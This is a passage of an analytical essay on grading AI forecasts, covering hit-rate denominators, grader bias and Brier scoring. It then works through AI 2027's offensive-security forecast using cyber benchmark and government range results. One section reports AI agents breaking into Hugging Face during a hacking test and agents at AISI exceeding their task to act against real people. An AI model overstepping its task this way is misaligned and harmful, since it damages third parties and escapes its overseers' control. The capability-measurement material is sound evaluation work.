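| AI 2027 Tracker, April 2026 | Confirmed, Ahead or On Track | 31, also leaving out Emerging | 87% |
| AI 2027 Tracker, April 2026 | Confirmed only | All 53 | 26% |
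| State of AI Report, 2026 | Hits | All 69 graded | 48% |
| State of AI Report, 2026 | Hits, with partials as half | All 69 graded | 57% |
| AI Forecast Ledger, September 2026 | Hits | 5 settled | 20% |
| AI Forecast Ledger, September 2026 | Hits or on track | All 11 | 36% |
| Edison, June 2026 | On track | All 8 | 38% |
| Edison, June 2026 | On track | 4, leaving out Open and Pending | 75% |

All these percentages are arithmetically correct. The 61% is a reasonable measure of how many testable predictions are going well. The 87% is misleading because it excludes the Emerging group. Those predictions show only early signs of coming true and may already be late, so excluding them removes many of the doubtful cases.

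To judge accuracy, a tracker should count only predictions whose closing date has passed. Otherwise early successes enter the count before any failures can. Suppose a forecaster predicts that 20 things will happen by the end of 2027, and 10 of them will, 3 of them by the end of 2026. At the end of 2026 the forecaster has three successes and no failures, which looks like a perfect record, but a year later the score is 50%.

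The choice of forecasts also affects the result. AI Forecast Ledger logs the "loudest" public predictions, and its four misses include Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* had a similar result, with one correct and one partly correct out of 12 predictions about that year. The correct one came from the sceptic Gary Marcus, who predicted that no single system would solve more than four of a list of difficult tasks. *2025 in AI predictions* warns of a selection effect, since people who make notable short-term predictions tend to expect impressive progress. Neither result is a fair estimate of AI forecasters' general accuracy.

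### Did risks arrive before capabilities?

In April 2026, the owner of the AI 2027 Tracker concluded that risks were arriving before the capabilities that were supposed to produce them. The owner said most capability predictions were behind schedule, while those about safety, security and governance were coming true early.

The tracker's counts don't support the first part. Only 4 of the 53 predictions were labelled Behind, and those 4 could be a majority of the capability predictions only if there were seven or fewer capability predictions in total. Some predictions labelled Emerging may also have been late, but the totals don't show how many, and they don't separate capabilities from risks.

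The second part depends on how the owner classified the evidence. The main example of an early risk was Mythos Preview's discovery of zero-days. Finding software flaws is also a capability, and it emerged from training in coding and reasoning. If the owner had classified it that way, the discovery would have counted as an early capability instead.

The predictions' dates create another bias. The zero-day prediction was for early 2027, while the SWE-bench prediction was for mid-2025. By April 2026, a prediction for 2027 could have come true early but couldn't yet have missed its date. If the security predictions mostly have later dates than the benchmark predictions, they will look more accurate even if both groups are equally accurate.

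When a reader questioned the claim, the owner narrowed it considerably, saying that some headline benchmarks and revenue were "broadly on time" and identifying more specific delays. SWE-bench scores appeared to have passed 85% about 10 to 12 months late. No one had published a clean score of 1.3 on the research benchmark RE-Bench, or clearly shown in public that AI made AI research 1.5 times as fast. Estimated training compute was also below the scenario's path, but the owner did not count this as a failure because the largest training run wasn't due until 2027.

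The narrower claim is that benchmark scores were rising roughly on schedule, but it was unclear whether this was leading to reliable work on long tasks and faster AI research. This claim is easier to defend, but it doesn't show that risks came first. A November estimate that AI speeds up Anthropic's progress 1.7-fold has since added evidence about research speed, but outsiders can't check its data. To test the original claim, someone would have to classify all 53 predictions without looking at their statuses, then compare the risk and capability predictions that have similar dates.

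### Errors of judgment

Even with a clear denominator, a score's accuracy depends on the verdict on each prediction. Each remedy below takes resources, so a small tracking project may not be able to use them all.

| Problem | Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The grader changes the criteria after seeing the result | Number each version and publish the verdict under the original one too | Readers get two verdicts, and nobody may still run the original test |
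| The grader reads the prediction with hindsight | Ask someone who doesn't know the result to say what the wording requires | It takes a second person, and everyone may know a famous result |
| Easy predictions count as much as hard ones | Compare the forecaster's probabilities with somebody else's from the same date | Few people publish probabilities for obscure claims |
| Concrete claims crowd out vague ones | List every claim first and report how many the scorecard leaves out | The scorecard is longer and has more undecidable entries |
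| Forecasters grade themselves | Name independent judges in advance | Judges need time or payment, and may misunderstand what the forecaster meant |

The State of AI Report promises never to edit a prediction's original wording. But its *AI predictions for 2027*, which lists every verdict, includes a prediction that a large AI company would acquire or build a company making chips for running AI models. According to a note, the 2024 edition "broadened" the wording to "acquires or builds". The report scored the prediction as a hit because OpenAI's chief executive was reportedly raising money and large cloud companies were designing their own chips.

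Two other hits were scored generously. One prediction was that a small image-recognition model would match the best score of the time, 90.88%, with a tenth of the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The model counted as a hit scored 89.53% with about a fifth of the parameters, so it missed both conditions. The other prediction was that an AI-generated song would reach the top ten of the US Billboard chart or a Spotify list of hits. The justification cites a song that had "already" done this and another that reached number 27 in Germany. Counting all three hits as misses would lower the report's strict score from 48% to 43%.

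Partials are even more subjective, and the State of AI Report advises readers to be suspicious of them. The prediction of an investigation into a generative AI company over the 2024 US election got a partial with the comment "Not yet, but there's still time." In the same year, the prediction that someone would spend over $1 billion training one model got a miss with an almost identical comment. The report also gave a partial to the prediction that opposition to data centres would sway the November 2026 US elections, before they had taken place. State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* then included that prediction among the strongest, while disclosing the partial grade. Outsiders can find these problems only because the report publishes a reason for every verdict.

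A grader can also change the criteria by deciding which measure matters. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within six months. *2025 in AI predictions* rates this as false "in the relevant sense", rejecting the number of lines as a measure. There are good reasons to reject it, but the prediction didn't specify another measure. A fairer log would give separate verdicts for lines of code and engineering work.

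Hindsight can affect how a grader interprets a whole argument. One prediction was that open-source AI would fade and leave American companies with a lasting advantage. Edison marked it Wrong, though it was still true on a narrower reading, that the very best models would remain private. Edison chose the reading that a careful person would have had in 2024, but that reading is hard to reconstruct in 2026. When a commenter objected that private companies still had an advantage, Edison accepted that "open source fades" and "private companies keep an advantage" are different claims. A tracker should grade them separately. In October, AI Forecast Ledger recorded that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, had ranked second to Claude Opus 5.5 on a widely used index, and that its developer had promised to release the weights by 4 November. This is further evidence against the first claim, but a private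 model is still ahead.

A simple count also hides how difficult the predictions were, because it gives a correct prediction that little would change the same weight as a correct prediction of a scientific breakthrough. The State of AI Report defends its hit rate by pointing out that most of its predictions were about unlikely events. But at least four of the 33 hits were predictions of little change: that Nvidia's challengers would not significantly weaken its position, that Nvidia would not complete its purchase of the chip designer Arm, that self-driving cars would remain mostly in development, and that global AI governance would make limited progress.

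Scorecards over-represent concrete claims because those are easier to grade. The Manifold question's creator excluded claims that nobody could resolve accurately, such as whether OpenAI has a secret model helping its researchers. That rule makes sense for a betting site, but secret models that speed up AI research are central to *AI 2027*. The scenario could score very well on the remaining claims even if its main argument is wrong.

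### Scoring probabilities

Some of these problems are smaller when forecasters publish probabilities. Understanding AI's *17 predictions for AI in 2026* (2025) includes one for every prediction. It gives a 75% chance that large technology companies will spend over $500 billion on capital projects, an 80% chance that OpenAI and Anthropic will both meet their revenue goals, and an 80% chance that leading models' context windows (the amount of text they can process at once) will stay at around a million tokens.

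The Brier score of such forecasts is the average of (q − o)², where q is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the first two predictions come true and the third fails. The squared errors are 0.0625, 0.04 and 0.64, and their average is about 0.248. Someone who said 50% every time would have scored 0.25, so two correct predictions out of three were barely better than guessing, because the failure came at 80%. If all three come true, the score is about 0.048. (Some tournaments add the squared errors for both possible outcomes, which doubles the score.)

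Forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. If someone believes the probability is p but states q, their expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term is a penalty for misreporting, which is zero only when q equals p. The second is the uncertainty in the event and doesn't depend on q. A count of hits doesn't penalize misreporting in this way, because a forecaster can improve it by making only safe predictions.

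Calibration is a separate test of whether events happen as often as the forecaster says they will. For example, about nine in ten predictions given a 90% chance should come true. But a calibrated forecaster can still be useless. Someone who gave a 48% chance to each of the State of AI Report's 69 predictions would have been almost perfectly calibrated, since 33 came true, but their Brier score would have been about 0.25.

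A table of statuses can't be scored in either way, because the statuses aren't tied to probabilities. Suppose 7 of the AI 2027 Tracker's 10 On Track predictions come true. If On Track meant a 60% chance, this would be slightly better than expected. If it meant 90%, there would be only about a 7% chance of seven or fewer successes, assuming the predictions are independent, and the result would suggest overconfidence. The State of AI Report has the same problem. Its 48% hit rate would show good calibration if each prediction had been given a probability of about 50%, but severe overconfidence if each had been given 80%.

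A prediction can't be scored, even if it has a probability attached, when nobody can determine whether it came true. In March 2026, traders on Manifold still gave a 28% chance that a company had released a model trained with 10²⁷ operations by the end of 2025. They were still unsure because AI companies rarely publish how much computation they use in training. A tracker should leave undecidable predictions out of the Brier score but report how many there were, because a forecaster could otherwise hide failures among them.

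The owner of a status table can still add probabilities to its open predictions, with a dated entry for each, and start scoring when those predictions reach their deadlines. It is too late to do this for settled predictions, because anyone choosing the probabilities now knows the results.

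## A worked case: expert-level offensive security

*AI 2027* bases its sentence about hackers on a table of dated values, so a tracker can start checking the forecast well before early 2027. Dean gives these values for the best model inside OpenBrain, the scenario's leading company.

### The forecast in numbers

| End of | Cybench score | Hacking horizon | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
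| December 2024 | 40% | 10 minutes | – |
| December 2025 | 80% | 50 minutes | 5.2 months |
| December 2026 | 100% | 5 hours | 4.6 months |
| April 2027 | – | 24 hours | 1.8 months |
| August 2027 | – | 400 hours | 1 month |

If the horizon grows steadily between December and April, it is about 11 hours at the end of February 2027, the month when the scenario's AI is only slightly worse than the best human hackers. In this forecast, "expert-level" therefore means completing half of the hacking jobs that would take a top team of five about 11 hours.

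Dean got the Cybench scores by fitting a logistic curve, the S-shape that benchmark scores often follow, then used the puzzles' solve times, divided by five, to convert the scores into horizons. A 50-minute horizon therefore corresponds to puzzles that took the fastest team about four hours, and a 5-hour horizon to the hardest puzzle.

The hardest puzzles therefore matter most. A logistic curve through 40% and 80% reaches about 96% a year later, which leaves one or two of the 40 puzzles unsolved. If those are the longest, the horizon falls short of five hours despite a nearly perfect score.

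At the end of 2025, the best published Cybench score was 82%, almost exactly what Dean expected of the best private model. His values for 2027 are harder to check because they depend on his forecast of how much AI speeds up AI research: a factor of 2 in December 2026, 5 in April 2027 and 25 in August 2027. If the horizon in April is shorter than he predicted, a tracker won't know whether he was wrong about hacking or about the research speedup.

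### One model, four dates

Lyptus Research has produced the closest thing to a direct measurement, using 291 tasks and the help of ten security professionals. Its founder, Peters, describes it as a non-profit AI safety group based in Australia. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that GPT-5.3-Codex had a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. The forecast for the end of 2026 is 5 hours, so raising the token budget alone moves the model from below the forecast to above it.

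Lyptus's times are for one expert, while Dean's are for a team of five. Five people might finish in a fifth of the time, or no sooner than one person if each step depends on the last. The table shows the date forecast for each of the resulting horizons.

| Token budget | Gain from a team of five | Team horizon | Forecast date for that horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | Five times as fast | 37 minutes | October 2025 |
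| 2 million | None | 3.1 hours | September 2026 |
| 10 million | Five times as fast | 2.1 hours | July 2026 |
| 10 million | None | 10.5 hours | February 2027 |

OpenAI released the model in February 2026, so it was between three months behind the forecast and a year ahead of it. If Lyptus's tasks are as tidy as competition puzzles, Dean's division by five also applies, and the lowest reading drops to about 7 minutes, which is below the forecast for the end of 2024.

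The effect of the budget is uncertain. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that security agents' Cybench scores rise with the budget. It says comparisons between budgets are most credible when researchers calculate what one completed run would have scored with a lower limit. Lyptus seems to have used a different method. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of its study, the 10.5-hour figure came from rerunning the tasks the model had failed, which gave the model a second attempt as well as more tokens.

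A second attempt could raise the time horizon considerably. In the software trend that Redwood Research extended, a model with a 16-hour horizon at 50% success had a 3-hour horizon at 80%. If hacking success declines with task length in the same way, and the two attempts are independent, a second attempt with the original token budget would raise the horizon from 3.1 hours to about 9. The true effect is probably smaller, because a model that fails a task for lack of knowledge will usually fail it again. Even so, it would be wrong to attribute the whole increase to the larger token budget.

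A test at true cost parity, as Dean's condition requires, might well give a longer horizon, however, because human wages would pay for far more computing than Lyptus allowed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a later test in which a newer OpenAI model used 73.1 million tokens in a $168 run, or about $2.30 per million. At that price, Lyptus's larger token budget costs $23, while an expert on $100 an hour earns $1,050 in 10.5 hours. Prices differ between models, so this comparison is approximate.

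The success rate used to measure a horizon also affects whether a model looks early or late against a forecast. Dean's forecasts are for 50% success, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) now reports horizons at 80%. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. If the ratio between the two horizons is the same as in the software trend, the model's 50% horizon would be about 85 minutes, which Dean didn't expect until April 2026. Comparing the 80% figure directly with his forecasts would make the model look late, because he expected a 16-minute horizon in April 2025, five months before it came out.

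Even two measurements at the same success rate can disagree. AISI put the 50% horizon for cyber tasks at over an hour in mid-2025. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, the forerunner of the Lyptus study, put it at 6 minutes in June, using different tasks. Peters (2025) later listed that paper's limitations, including that each model had only one attempt per task. Joining the 6-minute result to Lyptus's 3.1 hours would suggest that horizons doubled about every seven weeks. Lyptus's own trend has them doubling every 5.7 months, so most of the apparent jump must come from the change in method.

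Finally, none of these tasks has a defender who could cut off the model's access after a mistake.

### Comparing rates of growth

Growth rates avoid some of these problems. If a team of five is always three times as fast as one expert, switching between them changes every horizon by the same factor and leaves the doubling time unchanged. In November 2025, AISI estimated that cyber horizons were doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, and it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted.

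A doubling time of 4.7 months means 5.9-fold growth in a year, close to the sixfold growth Dean forecast for 2026. Lyptus's doubling time of 5.7 months means 4.3-fold growth. On this measure, Dean's forecast looks about right or slightly fast. Models since February have been ahead of AISI's trend.

The agreement won't last unless progress speeds up enormously. If the horizon reaches 5 hours at the end of 2026 and keeps doubling every 4.7 months, it will reach 24 hours in November 2027 instead of April, and 400 hours in mid-2029 instead of August 2027. A tracker who marks the forecast On pace in December 2026 should not assume it will still be on pace by the summer.

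### The log

The log below covers one forecast in eight entries. The probability is the chance that some system would pass the live-network milestone, a direct comparison with a top professional team, if the test took place in March 2027. Without that condition, the figure would partly measure whether anyone runs a test.

Scott Alexander's "80th percentile" reading of *AI 2027* implies about a 20% chance that events move at least that fast. Matching the best teams is harder than being slightly worse than them, so the log starts lower, at 10%. The ratios and probabilities are illustrative and don't come from any of the sources.

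| Date | Result | Milestone and outcome | Ratio | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | AISI reports the first model to complete any expert-level task | Isolated tasks: Open | 1.2 | 12% |
| 2026, on a February model | GPT-5.3-Codex completes none of Irregular's multi-stage scenarios | Undefended simulation: Open | 0.8 | 10% |
| 2026, on the same model | Lyptus measures a horizon of 3.1 or 10.5 hours | Isolated tasks: Open | 1.5 | 14% |
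| May 2026 | Two models exceed AISI's doubling trends | Isolated tasks: Open to Met | 1.5 | 19% |
| May 2026 | Models complete a 32-step range in 3 of 10 and 6 of 10 runs | Undefended simulation: Open to Met | 1.3 | 24% |
| September 2026 | OpenAI designates Astra as Critical | Real software: Open | 1.5 | 32% |
| July to November 2026 | AI agents break into real systems, and governments report AI-enabled attacks | Effects in the world: Open | 1.1 | 34% |
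| December 2026 | Two models solve AISI's hardest range in every completed run | Defended simulation: Open, referred to the judges | 2 | 51% |

The live-network milestone stays Open throughout. Together, the ratios multiply the odds by about 9. The starting estimate still matters after a year of striking results, since someone who started at 5% would now be at 33%, while someone who started at 20% would be at 70%.

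The ratios are modest because the entries overlap. Several concern the same models, and half come from AISI. A tracker who ignored the overlap and gave each of the seven favourable results a ratio of 2 would have reached 92%.

### From single tasks to whole networks

The December 2025 entry shows that AI could do some expert-level work, which falls far short of completing half of a set of expert-level tasks. Progress had been fast, since the best models in late 2023 had completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks. But in the results AISI reported from a simulated network, models still had low success rates beyond the first and easiest stage. A first expert-level success by December 2025 was perhaps 95% likely if the claim is true, and still perhaps 80% likely if AI would later fail against real defenders, which gives the ratio of 1.2.

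The two results on GPT-5.3-Codex point in opposite directions. Lyptus found that it could do half of the tasks that take an expert several hours. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* found that it did well on clearly defined tasks but completed no multi-stage scenario. *Model Evaluation* also found that it got worse when a task required long coordination or well-timed decisions, and attacking a live network requires both. A tracker who logged only Lyptus's time-horizon result would have raised the probability from 12% to 17% instead of 14%.

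By May 2026, Mythos Preview had completed all six of the AISI tasks estimated to take an expert eight hours or more. It succeeded in every run, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them and solved the sixth once AISI removed the limit. This meets the isolated-tasks milestone, if a task that takes an expert a full working day counts as expert-level. Six tasks are a small set, and AISI has few human timings for them, so the evidence deserves only a moderate quality rating. The tasks are also too easy to show how far beyond eight hours the models' ability extends, because the longest takes 12 hours.

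Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 was 2 to 3 months ahead. The index gets no separate entry because it mostly reflects the same models' skill at the same kind of task. However, AISI left open whether the two models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend, and the index is weak evidence for a faster trend because both models are ahead and they come from different companies.

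AISI's 32-step range, The Last Ones, tests whether a model can link its skills. GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10 runs and a newer version of Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. The second score meets the undefended-simulation milestone with a pass mark of half, although the true rate is very uncertain after only ten runs. The newer version was also the first model to complete AISI's other range, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs. Both ranges simulate small networks without defenders, and the model starts with network access. The same model had already mastered the long tasks, which made meeting this milestone more likely, so its ratio in the log is only 1.3.

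In September, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical after the model found previously unknown flaws in well-protected software. The real-software milestone stays Open because it also requires that maintainers confirm the flaws and that the search cost less than a professional team's. OpenAI was judging its own product, but an outside test supports the designation. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

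| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Real systems, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Real systems, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Real systems, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Real systems, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| Multi-stage scenarios | 27% | 59% |

Astra's score on multi-stage scenarios removes much of the doubt that GPT-5.3-Codex raised seven months earlier. But the empty Elite row matters just as much for a claim about matching the best people, and it is the main reason the ratio for September isn't higher.

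### Break-ins outside the tests

AI agents also reached real systems in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as METR reported in August. In a separate incident at AISI, agents under test went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes this incident as one of several across the sector. These cases show that agents can do harm outside a simulation without anyone telling them to, but not how the agents compare with experts, because nobody set a human team the same target.

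AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the incident and resumed most of its testing around the start of October. A tracker should therefore not treat the lack of new AISI results in those weeks as evidence of slower progress.

In the autumn, several governments reported cyberattacks. The European Commission temporarily shut down several applications after an attack it first detected on 22 October, according to WPXI's *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack, warns some services may go offline* (2026). In late November, an attack forced the UK's Department for Work and Pensions to take its online services down. Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026) also reports a breach of Canada's export-permit system and incidents in Italy, Switzerland, Czechia and the United States, though not all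 of those governments mentioned AI.

AI's role in these attacks is mostly unclear. Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, notes that the prime minister didn't say whether AI had helped human hackers or carried out the attack itself. His office said only that the attack's speed and nature "suggested" AI tools. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks but said they weren't exploiting new kinds of weakness. Canada's government likewise said that many of the weaknesses were well known and that AI helps attackers find and use them faster.

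No national agency has said what share of serious break-ins AI carried out without expert help, so the effects milestone stays Open. The attacks get a ratio of only 1.1 for the live-network claim, because a cheap, mediocre system trying thousands of badly protected targets would produce much the same news.

More capable systems may also take time to reach attackers. OpenAI reported in September that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own set of attempts to bypass its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Models that anyone can download have no lasting protection of this kind. The NCSC expects downloadable models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027, so a large effect is more likely after the forecast's closing date than before it.

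### Zero Energy

AISI published the most important result in the log on 1 December 2026. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with much stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra took control of it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Unlike 6 successes in 10, these scores leave little doubt that both Astra models cleared the pass mark, since the 95% interval for 12 out of 12 starts at about 74%.

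AISI had spent five months building the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The size of the update should depend on how much likelier the result is if the live-network claim is true than if it is false, rather than on how surprising the result was. A system that could beat the best teams might have solved Zero Energy, but so might one that would fail against alert defenders. If the first had a 60% chance of solving it and the second 30%, the likelihood ratio is 2.

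News reports of the test need checking against AISI's account. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's time as just over five hours, but that was its fastest run, and the median was 15.4 hours. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, calls the simulated network "weakly defended", but AISI had used that phrase for The Last Ones, so a tracker who copied it would have recorded the result under the wrong milestone.

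Some features of the test made success easier than it would be on a comparable real network. No human or AI was monitoring the test network, one of the usual Windows protections was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest security updates. A configuration error also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, although they had no login details.

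Other features made the test harder. AISI thinks that better harnesses, larger budgets or a human partner could improve the results, so it calls them "a floor, not a ceiling". The network also lacked the real users and old, half-forgotten systems that weaken security at many companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC's Peter Haigh thinks the network may have been more secure than many live business networks. He thinks it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some UK companies on their own. But he warns that the test does not prove that AI can reliably beat any hardened organization or evade a capable security team.

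The result meets most of the draft criteria for the defended simulation. A government body ran the test, the models had no human help, and the attempts finished before 31 March 2027. Nobody had published a solution, and the models had no internet access. The cost was also low enough. A team of five at $100 an hour each costs $500 an hour, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost as much as 20 minutes of the team's time.

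Two of the rules are harder to apply. The draft requires that "people or software" try to detect and stop the system. Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers, which literally meets this requirement but would disappoint anyone who expected a security team to respond to the attack. The draft also excludes attempts that reach the goal "through a fault in the test software", and the models did use the extra access that the configuration error gave them. But AISI's earlier ranges deliberately put the model inside the network, so the error may only have made this test like those.

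The three judges are there to settle disputes like this. They could reasonably decide that the milestone is Met, because the error changed where the models started, but the models still had to get past the main defences. They could also decide that the runs don't count and wait for AISI's planned corrected version, which will test starts outside and inside the network separately. A second version of the criteria can specify the starting position and require a human response team, but it should apply only to later tests.

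### Two verdicts

In December 2026, two careful readers can still disagree about whether AI has reached expert-level offensive security, as they could in October, but they can now write down the reasons they disagree.

| | Task standard | Team standard |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI must do | Take over a hardened simulated network with no planted way in | Match a top team of five on live networks whose staff respond to attacks |
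| Success rate | At least half of ten or more attempts | At least as high as the team's |
| Cost | Less than a professional team's | No more than the team's |
| Source | A government body that ran the test | An independent evaluator, with the owners' permission |
| Closing date | 31 March 2027 | 31 March 2027 |
| Verdict in December 2026 | Met, Early | Open, at 51% |

The task standard is defensible because it requires an AI system to complete a long, difficult piece of expert work reliably and without help. But anyone who adopts the standard now already knows the result, so only a tracker who recorded the standard before December can count the forecast as a success.

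The team standard is closer to what Dean meant by a hacking horizon, and to what most people would want to know about a real attack. It is also much harder to resolve, because companies rarely publish the results of security tests on their own networks, and a fair comparison would need a top human team to attack the same targets.

The next useful evidence would be a test on a cyber range with a human response team. The earlier indicator table lists the probability of success in such a test as 70% if AI can beat live defenders and 20% if it can't, so success would raise confidence from 51% to 78%, and failure would lower it to 28%. If nobody publishes a qualifying live-network test in time, the outcome becomes Undecidable.
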